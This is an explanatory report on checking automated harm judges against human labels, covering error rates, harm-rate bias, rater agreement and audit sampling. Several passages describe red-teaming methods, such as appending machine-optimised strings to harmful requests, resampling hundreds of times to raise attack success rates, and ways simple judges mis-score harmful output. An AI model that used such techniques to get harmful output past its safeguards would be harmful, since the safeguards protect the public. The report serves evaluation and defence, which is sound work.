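# Checking automated harm judges against human labels: single items, harm rates and system rankings

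## What a harm judge does and the three levels at which it can be checked

A harm judge is a computer program that labels texts as harmful or not harmful. The texts are usually the output of an AI system such as a chatbot, and each label stands in for a person's judgment of the same text. Developers and researchers use harm judges because language models produce far more text than people can read. They add up the labels and publish the totals as toxicity rates, attack success rates and safety rankings. Validating a judge means comparing its labels with human labels on the same texts to work out how far people can rely on those totals.

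Automated harm judges do much of the scoring in red teaming, where testers try to provoke an AI system into harmful behaviour. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 of them reported an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which a judge labels the system's answer harmful. To judge the answers, 39 papers used trained classifiers, 35 used prompted language models, 14 used lists of refusal phrases and only 13 used human annotators. Many papers combined methods.

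### The kinds of judge in use

**Refusal matching** is the simplest method. It counts a response as harmful if the response contains none of the phrases on a list, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". The list that Wan and colleagues took from earlier work has 37 entries, including "never" and "is not", so a complete set of instructions for making a weapon counts as a refusal if it contains the word "never". The method can also count harmless responses as harmful. When a tester asked one model for fake news, it wrote an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla and noted that the story was false. Refusal matching scored this as a successful attack because the model had not refused.

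**Trained classifiers** are models that have learned from labelled examples. Some learned to detect toxic language, meaning abuse and insults, and these can be nearly useless for other kinds of harm. Wan and colleagues ran one toxicity classifier on 1,040 responses to harmful requests, of which a human annotator had labelled 48 harmful. The classifier flagged three responses, none of them among the 48, because most of the harmful ones gave dangerous instructions in civil language. Safety classifiers cover a wider range of harms. The reviewed papers used Meta's Llama Guard most, and *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language benchmark, tests seven safety classifiers, including Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard. Classifiers also differ in what they take as input. Llama Guard 3 takes the request and the response together, whereas OpenAI's moderation tool scored the response alone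 in the test by Wan and colleagues, and it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. Some classifiers can also output "disputed", which the evaluator must convert to a yes or a no. *Who Judges the Judges?* reports the results both ways.

**Prompted language models** are general-purpose models given a text and written instructions for judging it. The instructions range from a single line asking for a harm rating between 1 and 5 to a rubric with many rules. OpenAI used graders of this kind for the safety scores in its GPT-5 system card, the document that accompanied the model's release. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, describes a variant in which Claude assesses its own conversation with a user straight after it responds. When a judge gives a score, somebody has to choose the cutoff for "harmful", and the choice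 can change the result a good deal. Wan and colleagues used a GPT-4o judge that rated harm from 1 to 5. From the same ratings, they got an attack success rate of 4.6% by counting scores of 3 and above, and 1.3% by counting only the maximum.

### The table of judge against human labels

When the judge and a person each give an output a yes-or-no label, there are four possible outcomes. The judge can flag a harmful text (a true positive) or miss it (a false negative). It can flag a harmless text (a false positive) or let it pass (a true negative).

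The sections that follow all use the same invented example. System A is a chatbot that gives 10,000 responses, of which 200 are harmful according to the human labels. The judge catches 160 of these and misses 40. It also wrongly flags 294 of the 9,800 harmless responses.

| | Human label: harmful | Human label: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 160 (true positives) | 294 (false positives) | 454 |
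| Judge does not flag | 40 (false negatives) | 9,506 (true negatives) | 9,546 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Six quantities come out of this table, and the rest of the report uses the same names and symbols for them.

| Quantity | Definition | System A |
|---|---|---|
| True harm rate, or prevalence (θ) | Harmful outputs as a share of all outputs | 200 / 10,000 = 2% |
| Flagged rate (q) | Flagged outputs as a share of all outputs | 454 / 10,000 = 4.54% |
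| Sensitivity, or recall (s) | Flagged outputs as a share of the harmful ones | 160 / 200 = 0.80 |
| False positive rate (f) | Flagged outputs as a share of the harmless ones | 294 / 9,800 = 0.03 |
| Precision | Harmful outputs as a share of the flagged ones | 160 / 454 = 0.35 |
| Youden's J | s − f | 0.80 − 0.03 = 0.77 |

Youden's J combines the judge's two error rates into one number. A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge that flagged 30% of texts at random would flag 30% of the harmful ones and 30% of the harmless ones, so its J would be 0 and its labels would carry no information. Values close to zero occur in practice. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large mark another model's answers to biology questions as right or wrong, and estimated the judge's J at 0.09, with a margin of error that included zero.

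Published error rates do not always use the denominators above. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) compares a judge with human labels on 270 responses and reports a "false positive rate" of 3.7% and a "false negative rate" of 9.6%. These are 10 and 26 errors, each divided by all 270 responses. Under the definitions here, the 10 should be divided by the number of harmless responses and the 26 by the number of harmful ones. The paper's precision of 94.4% implies roughly 75 harmless and 195 harmful responses, so the judge wrongly flags about 13% of harmless responses and misses about 13% of harmful ones. Using the printed 3.7% as f in a later calculation would understate the false positive rate by a factor of more than three.

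A judge's measured accuracy also depends on the reference it is compared with. Zhang and colleagues write that Claude's self-assessment flags 78% of potentially harmful conversations at a 1% false positive rate, but their reference is a stronger automated classifier. The 78% therefore measures agreement between two judges, and it equals s only if the stronger one is always right. Human labels can also be wrong. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the true criterion of harm, which evaluators generally cannot observe directly, from whatever applies it in practice. By its definition, a human annotator is a judge just as a program is. "Harmful" in the table above therefore means harmful according to the human reference label. The next section covers how to make that label trustworthy.

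### Three questions

**Is this response harmful?** A moderator who must act on single texts needs to answer this question, as does a developer cleaning a training set. The usual summary is the share of items on which judge and human agree. For System A, that is (160 + 9,506) out of 10,000, or 96.7%. A judge that never flagged anything would do better, at 98%, because humans labelled only 2% of the texts harmful. When harm is rare, most of the agreement comes from harmless texts, so researchers also use statistics such as Cohen's kappa that adjust for chance agreement.

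Whether System A's judge is good enough for single items depends on how its flags are used. About one in three of the 454 flagged texts is harmful. That may be tolerable if a moderator reads them all, but punishing users because of a flag alone would be wrong about two times in three. The judge does rather well as a filter, since deleting everything it flags lowers the harmful share of the remaining texts from 2% to 0.4%.

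**How common is harm?** Here nobody cares about any one response, only about θ. The tempting shortcut is to publish q in its place. For System A that means publishing 4.54% when the truth is 2%, so a judge that is right on 96.7% of items overstates the harm rate by a factor of more than two. The flagged rate has two ingredients, correct flags on harmful texts and false flags on harmless ones:

q = θ × s + (1 − θ) × f = 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 0.016 + 0.0294 = 0.0454

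The false flags alone come to 2.94% of all responses, more than the true harm rate, because the 3% false positive rate applies to 9,800 harmless responses, while the 80% sensitivity applies to only 200 harmful ones.

The same judge would instead understate the harm rate if harm were common. With s = 0.80 and f = 0.03, misses and false flags cancel when about 13% of outputs are harmful, and above that level misses outnumber false flags. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) is a real example of a judge understating harm. A GPT-4o-mini judge produces every harm rate in the paper, and two authors checked it by labelling 200 responses by hand. They found 112 unsafe. The judge agreed with them on 93% of the responses. That figure alone doesn't show whether the judge's harm rate is too high or too low, but 13 of its 14 errors were misses, so it flagged 50% of the responses where the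 humans flagged 56%.

System A is invented, but its numbers are plausible. Wan and colleagues labelled responses from two Llama chat models, each given 520 harmful requests with a machine-optimised string of characters appended as an attack. By the human labels, 48 of the 1,040 responses were harmful, a true harm rate of 4.6%. The table below gives the quantities for six of their judges, calculated from the counts of misses and false flags.

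| Judge | s | f | J | Precision | q (θ = 4.6%) | Items right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal matching | 0.85 | 0.027 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 6.5% | 96.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.94 | 0.020 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 6.3% | 97.8% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.56 | 0.006 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 3.2% | 97.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.27 | 0.045 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 5.6% | 92.3% |
| GPT-4o, 1–5 rating, no criteria | 0.67 | 0.016 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 4.6% | 96.9% |
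| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 0.81 | 0.008 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 4.5% | 98.4% |

Refusal matching performs almost the same as System A's judge. It is right on 96.7% of items but overestimates the harm rate by two-fifths. The HarmBench classifier, a safety classifier released with a red-teaming benchmark, is right slightly more often but misses nearly half of the harmful responses. The GPT-4o judge with the 1–5 scale reproduces the human rate exactly, because it misses 16 harmful responses and wrongly flags 16 harmless ones. This match is luck and would not hold in a population with more or less harm. All six rows rely on the labels of a single annotator, which Wan and colleagues treat as one explicit reference rather than as the truth.

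A harm rate also applies only to a particular population of conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports two very different rates for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a benchmark of deliberately difficult conversations, graders found that about 1.8% of responses broke the rules on hate and harassment. In a simulation built on a random sample of ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns "would be graded as violating" its harassment policy. The categories do not match exactly, but most of the gap surely comes from the choice of conversations.

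That wording is careful because it describes what a grader would flag, which is q. Four months earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) was less careful when it used automatic labels to estimate that 99.9534% of outputs "will not violate" the same policy, which is a claim about θ. The distinction matters at rates this low. A flagged rate of 8.6 in 100,000 includes false flags, so f was no higher than about 0.009%, but an f of that size would be enough to produce every flag without a single real violation. OpenAI warns that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours. For example, if System A's harm rate fell from 2% to 0.2% while the judge stayed the same, precision would drop from 35% to 5%.

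Buyers and regulators often want only to know which system is safer. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a public Safety Index on 1 December 2026 that scores AI models on how reliably they refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Developers also compare their own releases. OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% of outputs with GPT-5.5 to 0.07% with GPT-5.6 Sol. A difference of 0.02 percentage points in the judge's false positive rate between the two models could produce that gap on its own.

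In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, one attack method scores an ASR of 65% and another 40%. The claim that the first method works better is about the true success rates behind these numbers, not just the two test runs. It holds only if the two rates measure the same thing and the judge measures both validly. For the third question, the judge need not get either rate right, as long as its errors don't change the order of the systems.

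A judge can therefore pass one of these checks and fail another. System A's judge labels nearly every item correctly, but its estimate of the harm rate is off by a factor of two. It could still rank two chatbots correctly if it has the same s and f on both.

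## Writing the harm criterion and collecting human labels

If two raters mean different things by "harmful" when they label the items for System A's table, s and f have no clear meaning. The work therefore has to start with a written criterion.

### From a vague concept to a written rule

Chouldechova and colleagues base their account on measurement theory, the branch of social science that deals with things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence. Researchers start with a background concept like "safety", which people understand in different ways. They systematise it by choosing one meaning and writing it down precisely. They operationalise that definition by picking a set of requests and a judge, then run the test to get a number.

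Comparing a judge with human labels can expose measurement error caused by the judge misapplying a sensible rule. A bad rule is worse because the human raters will follow it too, so the comparison won't reveal the problem. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a rule that counts a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". A program could apply that rule with s = 1 and f = 0, but its labels would not measure safety.

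Real studies make a milder version of this mistake when they equate safety with refusal and count any answer to a request on a "harmful" list against the system. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at one published list of 160 such requests. Even without any attack, the judge in that study scored 31% to 52% of the requests as successes, depending on the model. One request is for tips on using adult dating apps. They found that, of the ten requests about political activities, answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven would be borderline and answering two would be fine.

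The definition also has to state whether the rate is a share of requests or a share of responses. One published comparison gave two attacks on a Llama 2 model success rates of 89% and 31%. The first attack got 392 responses to each request and a scoring model picked the most harmful-looking one, while the second got a single response. If a request has a 1% chance of drawing a harmful answer each time, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent unaltered requests to another Llama 2 model 50 times each. They counted a request as a success if any of the 50 answers was harmful and got a rate of 83%, not far below the 88% that an earlier study reported for the best of 17 specialised attacks. For System A, θ is a share of responses.

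### Compliance or consequence

Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only 5 (under 7%) write their own definition of harm. Another 23 (30%) give no definition, 23 adopt one from earlier work, and 18 leave the definition to the judge model. Adopting an existing definition can make results easier to compare, but an author who uses an existing classifier also adopts the harm categories its makers chose, often without listing them. The review covers papers from major venues that call their work red teaming, as of June 2025. One person coded each paper and a second checked the codes, so there is no measure of agreement between independent coders.

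The most important choice is whether to count a response as harmful whenever the system did what the harmful request asked (a compliance rule), or only if the response could also do some harm (a consequence rule). *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of judges in red teaming, uses a compliance rule with five levels, from outright refusal (1) to full compliance (5), and treats level 3 and above as harmful. Malicious code that would never run still counts if the model showed intent to comply. Wan and colleagues choose the rule according to the severity of the request. For weapons or hacking, agreeing and giving steps is enough, even if the steps would not work. For fake news or insults, the text must plausibly cause harm, so obvious jokes don't count. When a model agreed to explain how to make a bomb but then gave a recipe for sauce, the annotator labelled the response harmless because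 it did not carry out the request.

The right rule depends on the claim the number will support. A developer who wants to know whether safety training has made a model unwilling to help should count compliance. Someone estimating the danger to the public needs to count consequence, which is much harder to label. Wan and colleagues note that an annotator who can program can tell whether a code snippet would work, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. Some scales distinguish compliance from consequence. In *GuardTrace-VL* (2025), detailed harmful guidance scores 1 and intent to assist without concrete steps scores 0.5, so researchers can decide later whether to count the middle group as harmful.

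Writing a good harm criterion requires first reading some of the responses to be judged. Wan and colleagues' annotator labelled 520 pilot responses, used that experience to write the criterion, and finalized it before labelling the 1,040 responses behind the published results. The instructions must also say what the rater is judging. Annotators for *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) read the request and the response together but had to score only the response, since a polite refusal of a harmful request is harmless.

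### Choosing, training and protecting raters

Studies differ in whom they use as labellers. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) relies on three people with experience in safety evaluation, whom the researchers trained on a detailed specification for each type of harm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses 2,370 responses labelled by the researchers themselves and another 4,272 labels bought from a commercial service, whose workers first had to pass a quiz of ten pre-labelled examples. The researchers reviewed 90 of the bought assignments and agreed with 95% of them on whether the response was harmful. That is reassuring, but with 90 items the true figure could be anywhere from about 88% to 98%, and a few points of human error can distort results considerably when harm is rare.

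Raters should work without seeing the judge's verdict. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 crowd workers made more than 7,000 annotations. They tagged quotes from community conversations with themes, five workers to a quote, and some saw tags suggested by a language model. Workers were no faster with the suggestions but felt more confident, and they adopted the suggestions often enough to change the distribution of labels. Language models scored higher when graded against these assisted labels. The workers also answered check questions on which nearly everyone in a pilot had agreed. They failed about 12% of these checks with or without suggestions, so an attention check would not have revealed the problem.

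The texts in that experiment were not harmful, but the same mechanism applies to harm labels. In the extreme case, a rater who always copied the judge would give it s = 1 and f = 0. This is easy to prevent by hiding the judge's output until the rater has labeled the text. *DANGERLENS* (2026) hid both the judge's score and the name of the model that produced each text from annotators. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of classifying speakers from text, revealed the model's output only after annotators had made their first judgment.

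Most studies settle disagreements by majority vote or by adjudication, in which another person reviews the case. A majority vote among three raters is quick, but it discards the dissenting rater's reason, which may be correct and which an adjudicator could use. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), a paper on AI agents rather than harm, provides a good model for adjudication. The researchers freeze the definitions before drawing the sample, and two experts label independently, quoting evidence for each label. A third expert reads both sets of reasons and decides. The researchers keep the original labels alongside the decision, so readers can see how much the first two experts disagreed. In *GuardTrace-VL*, by contrast, three experts discussed a set of 50 samples until they agreed. The agreement figure of 0.74 comes from samples on which their first votes had conflicted, so it does not measure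 independent labelling of ordinary items.

Reading harmful text for hours can hurt raters. When Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) collected toxicity ratings at DeepMind for *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, an ethics committee reviewed the plan first. Training took about an hour and included a module on wellbeing. Raters were paid for their time rather than per item. They could mix in tasks without toxic content or opt out altogether, and some did opt out. The researchers also surveyed raters to track their wellbeing.

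### How far raters agree

Krippendorff's alpha is a common measure of agreement among several raters. It compares how much raters differ on the same item with how much they would differ by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average difference between two labels on the same item. Expected disagreement is the average difference between two labels drawn at random from the whole pool. Alpha is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when labels on the same item differ as much, on average, as labels drawn at random from the pool. It works with any number of raters, allows for missing labels, and can weight some disagreements more heavily than others.

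If 20% of all labels in a study are "toxic", two labels drawn at random will differ 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. If two labels on the same text differ 16% of the time, alpha is 1 − 0.16/0.32 = 0.5.

Welbl and colleagues (2021) had at least three people, from a pool of 49, rate each text as very toxic, toxic, not toxic or not sure. They counted the two toxic labels as 1, "not toxic" as 0 and "not sure" as 0.5. Agreement on their standard language model's texts had an alpha of 0.49, which they called fair and in line with earlier work. They defined toxicity as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion", which leaves raters to guess who is in the discussion. They warned that experts may disagree even with a better definition.

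Agreement on contested categories has not improved much. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.43 among crowd workers labelling hate speech on TikTok, with three workers per item. Such labels can still be useful. In the same study, an expert relabelled 120 items without seeing the crowd's answers and matched the majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. The expert also agreed with individual workers more (Cohen's kappa of 0.65) than the workers agreed with each other (0.47). One would expect this if workers understood the category in the same way but made scattered mistakes, which majority voting cancels out.

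Agreement also depends heavily on which items people label. The prompts in *Paved with True Intents* (2026) come from cases that a strong safety classifier got wrong, and the raters reached a kappa of only 0.55. In *BabelSafe* (2026), a benchmark covering 13 language settings, raters saw the written safety rule for each item and judged whether the item broke it. Their answers matched the benchmark's labels, which a language model had produced, on 88.1% of simple requests but on 72.6% of responses written to be borderline. Taking the raters' majority answer raised the 72.6% to 82.7%. By contrast, the three experts in *Beyond Binary Labels* all agreed on 97.88% of responses. High agreement may come from a clear rule or from easy items, and a reader can't tell which without knowing how the researchers chose the items.

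### When more than one label is defensible

A rater may think that "toxic" and "not toxic" are both reasonable labels for an item, because the text lacks context or the rule is vague. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. Majority voting assumes that each item has one correct label and that raters sometimes miss it. Most studies make raters pick a single label, which hides the indeterminacy. The alternative is to let raters pick every label they find defensible, which gives a "response set".

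Suppose 70 of 100 raters choose "not toxic" when they must pick one label. All 70 may think the text is plainly harmless, or 40 of them may have been willing to accept "toxic" as well. The forced choices are the same in both cases. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal raters' response sets (the labels they would accept) only if the instructions specify what to do when several labels seem right.

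They measured the practical effect on 11 existing rating tasks, including toxicity, factual consistency and relevance, with nine commercial language models as judges. They repeatedly asked each judge for both a single label and a response set. The judge that agreed best with the human forced choices performed up to 31% worse than the judge chosen by their own method, which scores agreement on response sets. In the toxicity task, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first on forced-choice agreement and Mistral Small ranked second from bottom. Mistral Small was the best judge when measured against response sets, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 was 30% less consistent with human decisions about which texts to filter out.

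A large weakness of these results is that Guerdan and colleagues had to model the human response sets instead of collecting them, because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. Their model has one main parameter, the probability that a rater who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. The toxicity reversal appears when this probability is about 0.3. They defend that value by noting that two of the judges had similar or higher ones, but other judges were below 0.1, and nobody measured it in people. The ranking of judges also changed in only some tasks. Still, the harm rate is sensitive to even small values, since raising the probability from 0 to 0.05 doubled the estimated share of toxic outputs.

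Their advice for collecting ratings is practical:

- Write instructions that settle ambiguous cases, for example by adding a "maybe" option for when both yes and no are reasonable.
- If that is impossible, ask raters for every label they consider defensible.
- If forced choices already exist, collect both kinds of rating on a small subset. About 100 items were nearly as good as full response sets in their experiments.
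- If forced choices are all there is, compare the judge with the spread of human labels and not just the majority.

Response sets may take raters more effort, but they leave the final decision to whoever uses the labels. A moderator may want to remove anything toxic on some reasonable reading, and a researcher can report lower and upper figures for a harm rate.

### What human errors do to the judge's score

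When harm is rare, even a small rate of human labeling errors can make a good judge look much worse than it is. Suppose 200 of System A's 10,000 responses are truly harmful. A human reader labels 90% of these correctly and mislabels 2% of the 9,800 harmless ones, making mistakes independently of the judge.

The reader labels 180 harmful responses correctly and adds 196 harmless ones by mistake, so 376 responses carry the label "harmful" and more than half of them are harmless. The judge flags 80% of the 180, which is 144, and 3% of the 196, which is about 6. Its apparent sensitivity is therefore 150 / 376, or 0.40, although its true sensitivity is 0.80. In general, if w is the share of human positives that are truly harmful, then:

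apparent s = w × s + (1 − w) × f

Here w is 180/376, or 0.48, so even a perfect judge would seem to miss more than half of the harm. The apparent false positive rate of the judge being checked rises only from 0.030 to 0.032, because the 20 harmful responses that the reader missed are a small share of the more than 9,600 labelled harmless. The apparent sensitivity is so low because harm is rare. With the same reader, the judge's sensitivity would appear to be 0.78 if half of all responses were harmful, and 0.09 at θ = 0.2%.

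The assumed error rates are not pessimistic. Two readers with these rates would agree on 96% of System A's responses, with an alpha of 0.42. Even readers with the level of agreement reported in *Beyond Binary Labels* would not be accurate enough. If every disagreement in that paper was one rater's mistake, each rater mislabelled about 0.7% of items. A reader who mislabelled 0.7% of System A's harmless responses, and still caught 90% of the harmful ones, would estimate the judge's sensitivity at 0.59.

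The fix that takes the least work is to have other people reread the items that humans labeled harmful, since the false positives are among them. In the table, each new reader is assumed to have the same error rates and to make mistakes independently.

| Labelling scheme | Extra readings | Labelled harmful | Of these, truly harmful | Apparent s | Apparent θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader per response | 0 | 376 | 180 | 0.40 | 3.8% |
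| A second reader rereads the positives, and both must say "harmful" | 376 | 166 | 162 | 0.78 | 1.7% |
| The same, but a third reader settles disagreements | 586 | 186 | 178 | 0.77 | 1.9% |
| Three readers for every response, majority vote | 20,000 | 206 | 194 | 0.76 | 2.1% |

Fewer than 600 extra readings correct the sensitivity estimate about as well as 20,000 do. This correction depends on readers making mistakes independently. If half of the 196 false positives come from an unclear rule that every reader misreads in the same way, requiring two readers to agree raises the apparent sensitivity only to 0.51, and the team needs to rewrite the rule.

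Rereading only the items where the human and the judge disagree makes the judge look more accurate than it is, because the mistakes they share are never corrected. In this example the bias is small. With a flawless second reading, System A's judge would appear to have a sensitivity of 0.82. The bias would be larger if the judge and the human reader tended to mislabel the same texts, such as harmless jokes full of swear words.

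Rereading positives also doesn't catch the 20 harmful responses that the first reader labeled harmless. They are about one in 480 of the 9,624 responses with that label, and finding them requires rereading some of those too.

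## Choosing which outputs people label when harm is rare

The reading schemes above assume that people label all 10,000 of System A's responses. Most teams can't afford that, so they label an audit sample, a subset drawn from the full set by a known random procedure. The procedure determines which of the judge's error rates they can estimate and how many labels they need.

### Why recall costs more than precision

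Measuring precision takes few labels because it depends only on the responses the judge flagged. About one in three of System A's 454 flagged responses is harmful, and labeling 200 of the 454 gives the precision to within about 5 percentage points.

Recall also depends on the harmful responses that the judge missed. System A has 40 of these among its 9,546 unflagged responses, or one in 239. Reading only the flagged responses can't show how many the judge missed, because they would be the same if it had missed 4,000.

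Some researchers label a sample of unflagged items but divide the misses they find by the number of items in the sample, which does not give the miss rate. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) uses a language model to find posts in which an AI agent discloses something about its owner. Annotators read 361 posts that the model had not flagged and found 6 disclosures, which the paper reports as a "false negative rate" of 1.7%. The miss rate, 1 − s, is the share of all disclosures that the model fails to flag. The annotators also found a precision of 77% among flagged posts. These figures imply a recall of about 71% if the model flags 5% of all posts, but 32% if it flags 1%. On the paper's definition, System A's judge would have a "false negative rate" of 0.4%, although it misses a fifth of the harm.

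### Simple random sampling

The simplest audit sample gives every response the same chance of selection. A random sample of 500 responses from System A contains about 10 harmful ones, of which the judge typically catches 8. This gives an estimated recall of 80%, with a 95% interval from 49% to 94%. The 490 harmless responses help estimate f but not s.

Narrowing the interval to about 10 points either side takes about 61 harmful responses, and so about 3,000 random labels. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) calculate that estimating a rate to within a fifth of its value, with 95% confidence, takes 865 random labels when the rate is 10%, 9,508 when it is 1% and 95,941 when it is 0.1%. By the same formula, estimating System A's miss rate among unflagged responses would take more than 22,000 labels, which is over twice the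 number of unflagged responses. With a correction for small populations, it would still take about 6,700.

In an audit of the social network Bluesky, *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026), annotators labelled 27 of 1,000 random posts from 2025 as harmful. Bluesky's moderation service had flagged 6 of the 27, a recall of 22%. With so few harmful posts, the 95% interval is roughly 11% to 41%. By the annotators' standard, moderation misses most harm, but the sample is too small to estimate recall precisely for particular kinds of harm. For the categories that Bluesky labels automatically, such as pornography, the service caught 6 of 10 harmful posts, or 60%, with an interval of 31% to 83%.

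### Stratifying by the judge's score

Most judges produce a score as well as a verdict, and harmful responses that the judge missed often have scores just below the cutoff. Stratified sampling uses this. The team splits the outputs into groups called strata, draws a random sample within each and scales the results back up. If stratum h holds N_h outputs, and people find k_h harmful ones among n_h labels, then:

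estimated harmful outputs = Σ N_h × (k_h / n_h)

Suppose 500 of System A's unflagged responses have borderline scores and contain 30 of the 40 misses, while the other 9,046 have low scores and contain the remaining 10. People label all 454 flagged responses and find the 160 harmful ones. They also label 250 borderline responses and find about 15 misses, which scales up to 30. They then label 250 low-scoring responses and most likely find none. If so, the estimated recall is 160 / (160 + 30 + 0), or 84%.

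This is close to the true 80%, but it assumes the low-scoring group contains no harmful responses because people found none. Each label in that group represents 36 responses, so finding one harmful response would have added 36 misses and cut the estimate to 71%. When people find no harm in n random labels, the rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper limit of 3/n on the group's harm rate. If a fraction p of the group is harmful, the chance of seeing no harm in n random labels is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients.

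For System A, the upper limit on the miss rate in the low-scoring group is 3/250, or 1.2%, which allows about 109 misses among the group's 9,046 outputs. Recall could then be as low as 160 / (160 + 30 + 109), or 54%. If 1,500 labels in that group still turned up no misses, the limit would drop to 18 misses and the floor on recall would rise to 77%. A team can't count on finding none, though, because with 10 misses in the group, 1,500 labels would turn up at least one about five times in six. Both floors also treat the 30 borderline misses as an exact count, and allowing for sampling error in that count would lower the 54% to about 52%.

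**Allocation** means choosing how many labels each stratum gets. The error in an estimated total is smallest when the number of labels in each stratum is proportional to N_h × √(p_h(1 − p_h)), where p_h is the harmful share of the stratum. Recall needs a further factor because it is a ratio. When recall s is 0.8, one extra miss changes it four times as much as one extra catch, so the formula gains a factor of s for unflagged strata and 1 − s for flagged ones. The table compares four ways of allocating 1,000 labels on System A, using its true counts.

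| Design | Flagged / borderline / low-scoring labels | Harmful responses found | Standard error of recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 45 / 50 / 905 | 20 | 8.5 points |
| Two strata, flagged and unflagged | 80 / 920 across all unflagged | 32 | 8.0 points |
| Three strata, equal shares | 333 / 333 / 334 | 138 | 6.7 points |
| Three strata, best shares for recall | 115 / 251 / 634 | 56 | 5.4 points |

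Separating flagged from unflagged responses barely helps, because the misses remain scattered through 9,546 responses. Most of the gain comes from using a score that concentrates the misses in a small band. The equal-shares design finds more than twice as many harmful responses as the last design but estimates recall less well, because most of the harmful responses it finds are flagged, while the main uncertainty is in the low-scoring group. Even with the best design, the expected number of harmful responses found in that group is less than one. The standard error for that design is therefore only a planning figure, and the report should also give the rule-of-three floor on recall, which is 69% if the 634 labels turn up no harmful responses.

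The best way to divide labels among strata depends on the harm rates that the team is trying to discover. Wei and colleagues therefore label a small pilot sample in each stratum and use the results to divide the remaining labels. If the pilot found no harm in a stratum, the estimated variance there would be zero and the stratum would get no more labels. To prevent this, they add one imaginary harmful label and one imaginary harmless label to every stratum before calculating the shares. They tested the method on 1.7 million news-site comments already labeled for toxicity, with a simple keyword filter standing in for the moderation system. The best versions needed about half as many labels as random sampling, and the worst saved no labels. Strata with equal numbers of comments worked better than strata with equal score ranges. When toxicity was rarer, larger pilots helped and extra strata hurt,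 because each stratum had too few labels to estimate its variance.

The estimate can be valid even if the score is inaccurate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes this point about a model's stated confidence in its own answers. The confidence is used only to sort the answers into groups, and the estimate is valid because answers are sampled at random within each group and the groups are weighted by their true sizes. A poor score doesn't bias the estimate, but it means people must label more outputs to reach the same precision.

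Leaving out the sampling weights biases the estimate of overall precision. Singh and colleagues report a precision of 83.7% for Bluesky's labels, from 1,000 flagged posts split about evenly among nine categories. The equal split was a sensible way to learn about each category, but it makes 83.7% an average over categories. Pornography makes up about 70% of the labels in those categories and had a precision of 100%, while "rude" makes up 2% and had 51%. Weighting each category by its published label count raises the overall precision to about 95%, which is a better estimate of the chance that a randomly chosen label from these categories is right.

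When the low-scoring group is very large, a second automated reader can search it before people do. In *Counting the Uncounted*, Rafe and Das (2026) looked for mentions of pregnancy in 5,018,079 Texas police reports of car crashes. A keyword screen flagged 6,840 reports. A model read all of these, plus 499,306 of the remainder to estimate what the screen missed, and people then labelled a sample stratified by the model's probabilities. This gave an estimate of 5,467 crashes, slightly more than the 5,333 the model confirmed among the flagged reports. If the screen and the model both miss a report, only the human labels from the lowest-probability stratum can reveal it, so the rule of three applies to those labels too.

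### Importance sampling

Strata treat all the outputs within a band alike. Importance sampling gives each output its own chance of selection, usually based on a score, and then corrects for the unequal chances. Let π_i be the chance that output i enters the sample. Let y_i be 1 if the human label is harmful and 0 otherwise, and let g_i be 1 if the judge flagged the output and 0 otherwise. Each sampled output gets the weight 1/π_i, so an output with a one in 36 chance counts for 36. Then:

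estimated recall = Σ (y_i × g_i / π_i) / Σ (y_i / π_i)

estimated precision = Σ (y_i × g_i / π_i) / Σ (g_i / π_i)

Both sums run over the sampled outputs. The same formulas cover simple random sampling, where all the weights are equal and cancel, and stratified sampling, where π_i is n_h / N_h.

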